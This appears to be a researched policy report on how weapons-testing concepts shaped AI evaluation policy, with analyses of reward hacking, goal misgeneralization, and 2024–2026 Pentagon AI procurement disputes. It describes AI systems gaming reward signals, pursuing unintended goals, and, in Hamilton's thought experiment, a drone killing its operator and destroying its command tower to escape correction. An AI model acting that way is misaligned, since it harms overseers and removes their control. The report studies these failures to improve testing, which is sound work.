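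NIST's definition of validation comes word for word from ISO 9000:2015, an international standard on quality management. Its definition of reliability closely resembles the one that the National Research Council gave military testers in 1998, as both refer to a required function and a fixed period. But reliability engineers in many industries define the term this way, so the resemblance probably reflects common training. ISO 9000 itself grew partly out of quality-control rules that Western armed forces set for their suppliers, though those rules covered how factories checked their work, not how weapons were tested in the field.

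Computer security is another possible source of this language, and the hardest to separate from defence. In 1983, the year Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon published criteria for evaluating "trusted" computer systems, with assurance as a basic requirement. Civilian security evaluation later built on that work. The words "trusted" and "assurance" could therefore have reached AI policy from the Pentagon without coming from weapons testing. The 2025 DARPA call combines the two traditions by using the weapons testers' term for an exercise in which a red team attacks the software.

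The evidence about people is weaker. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists 15 commissioners, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense, and Katharina McFarland had run Pentagon acquisition policy. NSCAI acknowledged that government agencies also lent it civilian and military staff. People who knew the Pentagon well therefore took part in the commission's work. But Work and McFarland had managed and bought weapons, and the independent testers were meant to check the judgement of the officials who bought them.

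The best evidence that this language came from weapons testing is the combination of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Engineers in most industries verify and validate, but "test and evaluation" is the Pentagon's usual name for judging what it buys. All four words appear together in the Pentagon's 2015 strategy, the commission's 2020 memorandum and NIST's 2023 framework. NIST's advice to separate builders from verifiers also resembles the complaints of the 1970 Blue Ribbon panel, although companies separate auditors from bookkeepers for the same reason. *NIST AI EO RFI Comments* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024), a submission to NIST, describes TEVV as the established one of four schools of AI testing, alongside newer ones that probe advanced models for dangerous abilities or borrow methods from psychology.

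Civilian AI policy took a label and an institutional example from weapons testing. Its definitions of that label came mostly from international quality standards, and its method of arguing from evidence owes at least as much to civil safety engineering as to weapons testing. All three fields involve judging a system against written requirements, which made their ideas easy to combine.

### A call that asked for more than performance

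The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, used some of DARPA's vocabulary in a civilian programme but asked for something broader. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, published on 27 February 2023, defines a "learning-enabled system" as one with machine-learning components embedded in it, much as DARPA's 2017 programme did.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* explains that safety takes "more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability". Systems must also withstand extreme events, and people must monitor them for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". A driverless car could have a good average over a million ordinary miles and still do something terrible when a bridge collapses ahead of it. Neema's monitors served a similar purpose, but NSF started from the premise that good ordinary performance is not enough.

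Through the programme, NSF also wanted to apply safety principles learned from building things like bridges and aeroplanes, according to Federal News Network. Michael Littman, an NSF official, told the outlet that he wanted software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt to the data that it's given".

Two private philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, co-funded the programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, to be passed on to research projects, and filed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards. Part of the money therefore came from a funder whose concerns about AI went well beyond whether a product met its specification.

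## Why a performance requirement leaves out the system's goals

Open Philanthropy joined the NSF programme because of a worry that had developed among AI researchers, who had worked out their own account of how a system can fail.

### A second account of failure

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely stated, and the system built for it produces unexpected harmful results. They granted that this happens in almost any branch of engineering. Their contribution was to sort accidents by where the process had gone wrong.

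Designers may train a system on too little data or on badly chosen data. Weapons testers would recognise this problem, since it was Simpson's explanation for the Air Force's overconfident target recogniser. Designers may also know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, for example when only a person can judge the result. Or they may write down the wrong objective, in which case harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A system with the wrong objective can do more harm as it gets better at its job, which contradicts the habit in weapons testing of treating a more reliable system as a safer one.

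The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for an office free of mess, it might switch off its camera so that it sees none. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking. They also worried about side effects. A robot that earns points only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything else it might break. The same problem arises with the robot arm in the Pentagon's guidebook.

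A year later, Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) made part of this measurable. They built small games in which the software is given one score, while a second, hidden score measures the behaviour the researchers want. If the two scores agree and the software does badly, it has a robustness problem. If they disagree, the fault is in the specification.

In September 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, started a blog on safety research. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced that the first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. An extract from the post, reprinted as *How DeepMind Plans to Build Safe AI* (2018), gives the aim as systems that "reliably function as intended". A Pentagon official could have written the same phrase, but the Pentagon mostly judges a system against its specification,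 whereas DeepMind listed the specification among the things that can go wrong. DeepMind also used "assurance" to cover whether people can analyse and understand a system, while in defence the word means confidence backed by evidence.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, presented the division to defence readers in 2021. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) listed weapons platforms among the critical systems that fragile machine learning could cripple. A CSET overview contrasted machine learning with aircraft control, where engineers can guarantee a very low chance of failure. Rudner and Toner (2021) then devoted a brief for policymakers, in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, to specification. Their acknowledgements thank both Maini and Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, so there was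 at least some contact between the two traditions. CSET noted that Toner also gave an interview on AI failures to National Defense magazine, and the security site OODA Loop (2021) explained reward hacking using the computer in the film *WarGames*. This suggests that the idea reached defence readers, but not that any test office changed its rules because of it.

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want. The design specification is the objective they build into the system, usually a simplified stand-in for the ideal. The revealed specification is what the system actually does. In the case of the radar-hunting drone, the army wants radar trucks destroyed and nothing else harmed, the engineers write a reward for simulated hits, and the drone bombs a substation.

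### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

Some cases of gaming a score are clear. LawAI's *The governance misspecification problem* describes a 2016 OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game in which the reward did not depend on the boat's place in the race. According to Rudner and Toner, the boat learned to collect points by circling in a harbour, repeatedly caught fire, and never finished the race.

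DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials are a military case that is more open to dispute. In this simulated contest in August 2020, a learned program beat an F-16 pilot five times out of five. Eight teams entered programs, and the aircraft fought with guns only. In matches between two programs, the organisers ran 20 different set-ups, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020).

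The winning program, built by a small company, Heron Systems, would fly straight at its opponent while firing and veer away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Two jets flying at each other, each at 200 metres a second, would close that gap in less than a tenth of a second. Against other programs, Heron's scored 213 kills and lost 16 times.

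Human pilots may not practise this kind of attack. The training rules in the U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), which took effect six weeks before the final, normally require fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart. A pilot must also stop a gun attack made from within 45 degrees of the other aircraft's nose once the range is under 9,000 feet. The rules exist to prevent collisions, but the Center for Public Integrity points out that in war, too, a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

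Whether the program gamed its score depends on what DARPA wanted from it. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* describes the head-on shot as a real advantage. A pilot in a head-on pass has about three seconds to aim while trying not to hit the other aircraft, and the program made the shot several times. GTRI, the research institute behind one of the losing programs, also treated the tactic as a sign of what the AI had learned on its own. An air force might accept a high risk of collision for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, but it would not for one that flies beside crewed jets. More fights in the same simulator could not settle which of these views the score should have reflected, because the disagreement is about the ideal specification. The simulation also favored the program. An Air Force pilot who co-hosted the event called its aim "superhuman"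 but warned that the contest was far from real F-16 training, according to Aviation Today (2020).

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), the engineers who ran the contest, warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that awarding a program points during a fight tends to encourage behaviour that is "unintended or not in the spirit of the game". Engineers often award such points, perhaps for getting behind the enemy, because a program scored only at the end of a fight has little to learn from. When DeMay and colleagues trained opponents for the teams to practise against, they relied instead on easier fights that gradually became harder. Their warning came from building their own programs, and they do not say how Heron scored its program.

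When learned programs flew a real F-16 in mock dogfights in 2023, the team wrote safety rules into the software, sometimes changing it within a day. The aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Once people notice a missing rule and can state it, they can add it to the requirements and test for it in the usual way.

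### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and tries to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to play it. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted, so its failure was not due to a badly chosen score. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end.

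*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the researchers then moved the coin, the agent could still play, but it ran to the end of the level and often skipped the coin on the way. When it did pick up the coin, it seemed to do so by accident. The researchers call the videos on the project's website, *Goal Misgeneralization*, "cherry-picked", so the videos show what the fault looks like but not how common it is.

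The Pentagon's main precaution for learned models, a test set that developers never see, would not have revealed this. Even if the testers had tried a thousand new levels of the standard game, the coin would have been at the right-hand end of every one.

The fault also fits awkwardly into DeepMind's division. It is a robustness problem by the 2017 rule, because the score the agent received matched what the researchers wanted. They at first called it an "objective robustness failure". But poor robustness usually means that a system copes badly with something new, whereas this agent kept its skill and used it to get to the wrong place.

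Both faults were visible. DARPA broadcast the dogfights live, and anyone who watches the CoinRun agent can see it run past the coin. Neither program changed its behavior because it was being tested, as some later AI models have. But a tester who recorded only the dogfighting program's kills and the CoinRun agent's successes on the standard levels would still have reported excellent results for both.

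### Different goals, identical results

The CoinRun result suggests a general argument about weapons that learn from rewards:

1. A requirement scores what happens in a trial, such as whether the drone hit a listed truck.
2. Two drones that steer towards different outcomes can do the same things in every trial the testers run.
3. If they do the same things, they get the same scores.
4. So a passing score cannot show which outcome a drone steers towards.

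The argument depends mostly on its second step, which CoinRun demonstrates in one case. Machine-learning researchers call a broader version of this step underspecification. In 2020, 40 researchers, most of them at Google, gave it as a reason why models that test well fail in use. Datanami's *Googlers Speak Out on the Scourge of ML Underspecification* (2020) quotes their definition, under which a training process is underspecified if it can return "many predictors with equivalently strong held-out performance", meaning performance on examples kept back from training. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), by two of those researchers, D’Amour and Heller, mentions vision models that are surprisingly sensitive to irrelevant features. A predictor that labels pictures need not have a goal, so this work only partly supports the second step. But it makes it hard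 to believe that a good score is usually compatible with only one way of behaving.

The two possible versions of the radar-hunting drone would get the same results in some trials and different results in others.

| Trial | Version that steers towards destroyed trucks | Version that steers towards silent radars |
|---|---|---|
| The radar runs off a generator on its truck | Hits the truck | Hits the truck |
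| The same, at night and under jamming | Hits the truck | Hits the truck |
| The crew switches the radar off as the drone approaches | Hits the truck | Flies on |
| Three radars draw power from one substation | Hits a truck | Hits the substation |

The second version misses a target when the radar is switched off. Testers would record the miss, but they could easily explain it by saying that the drone lost the radio signal it was following. They would then be treating evidence of a wrong goal as a familiar kind of fault, and the engineers might spend months improving the drone's camera.

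Probability theory gives the argument a more exact form. Call the goals A and B. The odds between them after a test are

P(A | pass) / P(B | pass) = [P(pass | A) / P(pass | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds before the test, and the middle fraction is the ratio of the two versions' chances of passing. If both versions hit trucks equally often in the conditions tested, that ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Suppose the engineers start out thinking that the right goal is nine times as likely as the wrong one. After 299 successful flights in those conditions, enough to support a claim of 99 percent reliability, the odds are still 9 to 1. If they then run one trial with the substation, which the right version passes 90 percent of the time and the wrong version 5 percent, a pass raises the odds to 162 to 1.

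This proves that tests can miss a wrong goal, but not how often training produces one. The odds, before testing, that the drone has a wrong goal must be estimated from something other than its scores, such as knowledge of how the engineers trained it or records of its internal decisions.

### Would the directive call it a failure?

Directive 3000.09 defines failure partly as an inability "to perform as intended or designed". On a broad reading, that covers the drone at the substation, because its commanders intended it to attack radar trucks and it attacked something else. The directive does not list learned goals among the causes of failure, but the list is open-ended, so the omission does not matter. The strike would also be an unintended engagement, whatever its cause.

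A narrower reading emphasizes the word "inability". The drone was able to hit radar trucks and had done so on every test flight, and none of its functions had degraded. The causes the directive names either impair a weapon's performance, like jamming and coding errors, or put it in situations it wasn't prepared for. Flying an excellent route to the wrong target doesn't much resemble any of them.

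The broad reading is better because under the narrow one the Pentagon would treat a bombed substation as a success, which nobody who drafted the directive can have wanted. But on either reading, the drone fails only once it strikes. The week before, it had the same goal but no unintended engagements, so testers had nothing to count against it under the definition.

### "A goal is only behaviour nobody has tested"

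Testers can reasonably reply that they don't need the word "goal". On their view, saying that the CoinRun agent had the wrong goal just describes what it does when someone moves the coin. The researchers found an untested condition, and the remedy is to test more conditions. The failure would then be a case where the old assumption that trials resemble real use didn't hold.

Much of the testers' answer is right. People learn about a system's goals mostly from what it does, and the researchers found the fault by changing the conditions in an ordinary way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning. The distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly means understanding how the environment works and the goal corresponds to the reward. For a model that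 only labels trucks, the testers' answer may be enough.

Adding test conditions works less well for a drone that chooses its own actions, because somebody has to decide which conditions to add. Suppose the two goals call for different actions in one of every 100 situations, and testers choose situations at random. Sixty flights then have a 45 percent chance of including at least one such case, and 322 flights have a 96 percent chance. But if every radar on the range has its own generator, such cases never arise there, and the chance is zero however long testing goes on. A tester who suspects that the drone steers towards silent radars can go straight to the substation. A tester with only a list of conditions such as weather, light and jamming has no particular reason to think of the electricity supply.

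A wrong goal also makes a failure rate an unreliable guide to how much damage to expect. The usual calculations assume that flights are independent and face the same mix of conditions. But every copy of the drone has the same goal, and an enemy can change the conditions. If the enemy connects its radars to the public grid, a fault that appeared in one situation in 100 could appear on nearly every flight.

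### "Intent is already in the rules"

Testers can also point out that the Department of Defense's directive repeatedly refers to intent. A weapon must finish its attacks in a way "consistent with commander and operator intentions". Before the military fields it, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct "any unintended system behaviors that may be observed or discovered" in later use.

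Critics of weapons testing tend to underrate this defence. In Rudner and Toner's terms, verification compares what the system does with the design specification, and validation compares it with the ideal specification. Weapons testers had learned from cases like the Sergeant York that a requirements document can be wrong, long before AI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game.

But the intentions in the directive are a commander's intentions about where, when and what to attack. No official has to find out what goals the weapon itself has. The rule on unintended behaviour applies once somebody has observed or discovered the behaviour, but Rudner and Toner are most concerned about faults that tests miss and that become apparent only over a long time or at large scale. They wrote in 2021 that no widely applicable method could ensure that a system would keep behaving as its designers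 wanted.

They suggest that anyone considering using machine learning ask what objective its designers specified and what perverse behaviour it could encourage. Officials who review an autonomous weapon could ask both questions. The directive doesn't require them to look at the scoring rule used in training, but its AI principles call for auditable design procedures and documentation, which gives officials grounds to request it. Reading the rule might well have exposed the flaw in the boat's reward, and a pilot who read a score based only on kills might have predicted the head-on attacks. Reading the rule would not have helped with CoinRun, where the rule was correct.

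### "Narrow weapons cannot make plans"

The last reply is that a weapon built for one task has no plans of its own, so talk of its goals is science fiction. Rudner and Toner give this some support, arguing that in simple, circumscribed uses people will often catch specification problems quickly, and the damage from the rest is likely to be limited. Many systems also run alongside hand-written rules that block unwanted behaviour. The testers are right about a drone whose only learned part is the program that labels trucks, because ordinary code does the navigating and attacking, and no part of it could steer towards silent radars.

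CoinRun shows, however, that a system can learn an unintended goal without planning. Its agent only ran and jumped through a cartoon landscape, but it learned to pursue something other than the coin because it was trained with a reward on levels where the coin was always at the end. Heron's program was similarly limited, since it could only dogfight. For a weapon, it is more useful to ask whether reward has shaped its choice of actions, or only the labels it assigns, than to ask whether it plans.

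*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that existing frameworks do not distinguish conventional autonomous weapons from those whose use of modern AI creates new risks, and proposes a definition based on how systems behave. Directive 3000.09 adds some tests for AI, but it defines an autonomous weapon by whether the weapon can select and engage targets by itself. This puts a defensive gun with hand-written rules in the same class as a drone that learned its tactics from reward.

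In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the best-known story about a weapon with a goal of its own at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

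Newspapers around the world reported this as something that had happened in an Air Force simulation. The Air Force denied it, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it, though he still thought the outcome plausible.

Its logic can still be checked with invented numbers. Suppose ten missile sites are worth ten points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three. A drone that obeys scores 70, and one that first kills the operator scores 100. If the trainers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that plan scores 50, which is less than obeying. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so a drone that does that instead scores 100. This is the problem of the vase again, since the trainers penalised only the bad act they had thought of.

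Ordinary reinforcement learning could produce such a drone only if the simulation included an operator who could be killed and a tower that could be destroyed, and the drone found those attacks by trial and error. A simulator built to practise attacks on missile sites would probably include neither, so the testers' reply is a strong answer to Hamilton's story if the drone's behaviour comes only from its training there. The reply would be much weaker if the drone's software already contained information about what communications towers are for.

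## Buying general-purpose models under weapons-testing rules, 2024 to 2026

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Engineers call such models general-purpose because the same one can draft a letter, write software or suggest where to look for a radar truck. Their training text includes a lot about communications towers, electricity grids and chains of command. DOT&E's manual on testing AI-enabled systems excludes general-purpose models for now.

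### A product without a mission profile

Suppose the artillery unit that flies the radar-hunting drone gets a general-purpose model on its headquarters computers. An officer asks it to choose search areas, a mechanic pastes in error codes from a launcher, and a clerk asks it to summarise intercepted radio messages. The drone's testers could work within set limits of five vehicle types, 40 minutes and 100 square kilometres, but the model's testers have no such limits because the army bought it before anyone had settled on these three uses.

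The stated purpose can be too loose for testers to count successes against it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Contract papers described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) commit the companies to tools that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

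The model's environment is just as open. It consists of whatever people type and any documents and software they connect to the model, whereas the drone's consists of terrain, weather and an enemy. The supplier also keeps replacing the model, and the Pentagon wants the replacements quickly.

Suppose testers sort the unit's requests into 200 kinds of task and want to show 99 percent reliability on each, at 95 percent confidence. By the zero-failure formula, they need 299 correct answers per task, or 59,800 in all. A computer can mark answers in arithmetic or code within minutes. But if an officer needs ten minutes to judge each answer, such as a search area or a summary, marking them all takes almost 10,000 hours, or a month's work for about 60 people, and the work has to be repeated for the next version.

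Testers can reasonably reduce the amount of testing. Results from the last version are some evidence about the next, and a unit can restrict the model to a few jobs and test only those. Restricting the jobs makes it possible to test against a specification again, because each test covers the model doing one particular job. It gives less protection against a fault in the model itself, which is present in every job.

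### Two kinds of test in the 2024 memorandum

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (October 2024), President Biden's officials expected shared, multi-purpose AI to take over work that agencies had given to "individual bespoke tools". They also divided the testing between two groups.

Under the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, would test companies' most advanced models before release if the companies agreed. It had 180 days to start testing at least two. Its testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with the same abilities. Agencies that wanted to use a model would judge whether it suited their purposes, and the memorandum expressly excluded the institute from that decision.

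The institute's tests drew little from weapons testing. Someone who checks whether a model can run a cyberattack by itself has no military requirement to score it against, and a better performance is more worrying. But these tests still measure ability, and cannot show whether a model that is able to attack has any tendency to do so. They can put a limit on the damage to expect from an unintended goal, since a model that cannot carry out an attack will not do so whatever goal it is pursuing.

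The agencies' half of the work was the usual task of assuring that a system performs as specified. Neither half included finding out what goals a model had acquired. The White House did tell the Pentagon and other agencies to prioritize safety research, and it suggested interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one possible subject.

Even then, some deadlines were tight. Nuclear specialists at the Energy Department had 30 days after receiving a model to complete a first evaluation of its nuclear and radiological knowledge. Fifteen months later, the Pentagon set a 30-day target for getting a new model to the troops.

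### The case for speed

That target comes from the Department of War (2026) AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior leaders on 9 January. He wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "the risks of imperfect alignment."

He did not define alignment. In a large bureaucracy the word often means agreement among offices, and the sentence appears in a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may not have meant the problem AI researchers call alignment. Basumallik and colleagues take the sentence as a preview of how the department will weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks.

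The consequences for testers are clearer. Suppliers' ability to deliver a new model within 30 days of its public release becomes a "primary procurement criterion". A list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, alongside contracting and hiring. The wording leaves some doubt about whether testing is itself a blocker, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that it is. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from statute. It therefore cannot waive the law on operational testing, but it could waive much of the guidance on testing AI, which the department wrote itself.

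Hegseth argued that commercial models are getting "smarter and more robust every day" and that a force using models "months or years old" gives its adversaries an advantage. He wanted to find faults by having operators use the tools and report back within days, and to send out updates faster than the enemy could adapt. He also told officials to judge risks as they would in wartime, when a late weapon, like a faulty one, can lead to deaths. In his memorandum, Biden made a milder version of this argument, warning that the country could lose ground if the government did not act with "responsible speed".

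The argument is strongest for faults that are rare but easy to see. Hegseth planned to give models to three million military and civilian staff. If each asked one question a day, a fault that occurs once in a million answers would appear about three times a day. A test with 59,800 answers would have about a 6 percent chance of catching it.

It is much weaker for faults that users can't recognise. An officer who receives a plausible search area can't tell that the model passed over a better one, so nobody complains. Hegseth ordered officials to track the systems' effect on missions and how much people used them, but the usage measure would count this officer as satisfied.

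He was concerned about one kind of hidden tendency. He barred models with ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers, and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. The Pentagon issued further guidance to its buyers in October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) links that guidance to the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Pentagon therefore accepts that a capable model may have leanings its buyer doesn't want. But testers already know to look for political leanings, and they can do so by asking the model questions.

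### Two complaints about reliability

In the same memo, Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company refused the new language on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

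Anthropic objected to the use of AI in autonomous weapons on performance grounds, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough to be used safely in them, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Its objection to domestic surveillance was about rights, so better test results would not have answered it.

The Pentagon also complained of unreliability, but it meant that a tool might stop working when soldiers needed it. If a supplier can restrict a model's uses, commanders can't be sure of having it during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, calls the problem "operational uncertainty". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court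 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges had suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough for the Pentagon's decision.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were both unsure what a model would do. From this, Anthropic concluded that models should not be used in some weapons, while the Pentagon concluded that the supplier should have no say in that decision.

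Testers could measure the risk that concerned Anthropic by putting a model in charge of the radar-hunting drone and counting wrong attacks over 322 flights. They could measure the risk that concerned the Pentagon by giving the model several thousand lawful orders, including grim ones, and counting refusals. They would need both tests, because a model that never refuses an order may still attack the wrong target.

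The count of refusals raises a difficulty that the Sergeant York's testers never had. Ford and the Army disagreed about many things, but both wanted the gun to fire. If a supplier trains a model to refuse certain requests and it does so, the model behaves as its designer intended but fails to do what its user wanted. Alignment could mean serving either of them, so a tester can't score it until someone decides whose intentions take priority.

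The courts have not resolved the dispute. Hegseth acted against Anthropic under two separate laws, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of them as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence for its actions "slim." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

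On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a national-security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the request. The judges are deciding whether Hegseth acted lawfully, so even a final ruling may not settle whether any model is reliable enough for a weapon.

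### The directive in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal. The contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) cites Directive 3000.09, under which the Pentagon must test, verify and validate AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, thoroughly enough to be sure that the AI will "perform as intended in realistic environments".

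This clause requires assured performance in language close to the directive's own, and it adds little to what the Pentagon already had to do. Its main effect may come from naming the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the policies of the time even if they later change. On that reading, the new directive that President Trump has since ordered could not lower the standard for OpenAI's models.

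Another clause prohibits using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law or policy requires human control. Since the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack, this clause may exclude little by itself. OpenAI relies more on supplying its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the software on board. That argument is convincing for a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming, but less so for one with a working link, which could receive its targets from a model in a data centre.

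OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software around the model, which includes classifiers that check how people use it. The company can update these classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model. OpenAI presents this as a safeguard, and it may well be one, but it also means that the system may later refuse requests it accepted during the trials.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted AI models that refuse fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes papers that call for models with "minimal refusal rates", in a section on testing, evaluation and refinement. OpenAI says it rejected this wording, and the Pentagon says that no active contract with the company contains it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.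 The contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text before release, so outsiders can't tell what the tests are supposed to show. A refusal rate would be easy to measure, but a model could achieve the lowest rate by agreeing to everything, including requests it should refuse.

Under the 2025 agreements, all four companies were also to help judge risk by forecasting for the Pentagon what dangers their own future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, who also criticised the cuts to DOT&E, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. The Blue Ribbon panel had made a similar complaint about the Army's developers. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies know best what is coming, which is probably true, as it was of the Army's developers.

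### Four definitions in NSPM-11

President Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum on 5 June 2026. Under its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Each word has a definition:

| Term | Definition | What testers could measure |
|---|---|---|
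| Reliability | "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Failures per trial or per hour |
| Robustness | "the ability of a system to maintain a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions" | The fall in its score when conditions change |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives" | No settled measure |
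| Controllability | The ability to monitor how a system operates and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed" | The time people take to notice a fault and stop it |

The first two, reliability and robustness, are forms of assured performance. Reliability depends on a requirement and stated conditions, as it did for the National Research Council in 1998. Robustness goes further than most weapons tests by including conditions nobody planned for, but it still means maintaining performance. The CoinRun agent would have counted as robust on a loose reading, since it kept its skill when the coin moved.

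Controllability resembles the Pentagon's older "governable" principle. It can limit the harm from an unintended goal even if no one knows what the goal is, as long as people notice in time that something is wrong.

Steerability is different because it refers to a system's internal processes and the objectives it pursues. It is closer to a definition of alignment than anything in Directive 3000.09.

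Opinions differ on how much the new memorandum, NSPM-11, changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told Breaking Defense that he did not see a "dramatic break" and that the text emphasised "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". The testing provisions partly support both views. NSPM-11 has no counterpart to the 2024 orders to check new models for dangerous abilities, though other parts of the government could still do such checks. It keeps testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and adds plans for a national security test range for AI if Congress provides the money.

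It also contains a rule on suppliers that appears to respond to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or "materially modify" it, without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers should welcome this rule because it protects the assumption that the system tested is the system fielded. The rule is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's full discretion over its safety stack, unless a new classifier does not count as a material change. It also conflicts with the 30-day target, because a new model is clearly a material change and somebody has to examine it before approving it.

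### What could show that a model is steerable

The definition is about the ability to shape a system, so the evidence has to cover people and their methods as well as the finished model. The people who can make the deepest changes to a commercial model usually work for its supplier.

A tester could start by checking whether the model follows instructions. Suppose the artillery unit gives its model 300 planning problems, first telling it to find as many radar trucks as possible and then telling it to spare the drones' batteries. If the plans change as they should, the model follows instructions in these conditions. That is useful to know, but it is another measure of performance, and a model that had learned to produce whatever its graders liked would get the same score.

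A better trial would put the instruction in conflict with another objective that training might have produced. For example, it could use graders known to prefer confident plans and a case where the honest answer is that nobody knows where the trucks are. Like the substation trial, this works only if somebody has guessed the other objective.

A third approach tests the methods for looking inside a model. Engineers train some models to have a wrong objective and leave others alone, and auditors who don't know which are which examine them all. Suppose the auditors find 80 percent of the planted objectives and raise a false alarm on 10 percent of the clean models. They then examine a model that, like the drone, has 9 to 1 odds of having the right objective. If they find nothing, the odds improve by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, to about 40 to 1, whereas the drone's 299 successful flights had not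 changed its odds.

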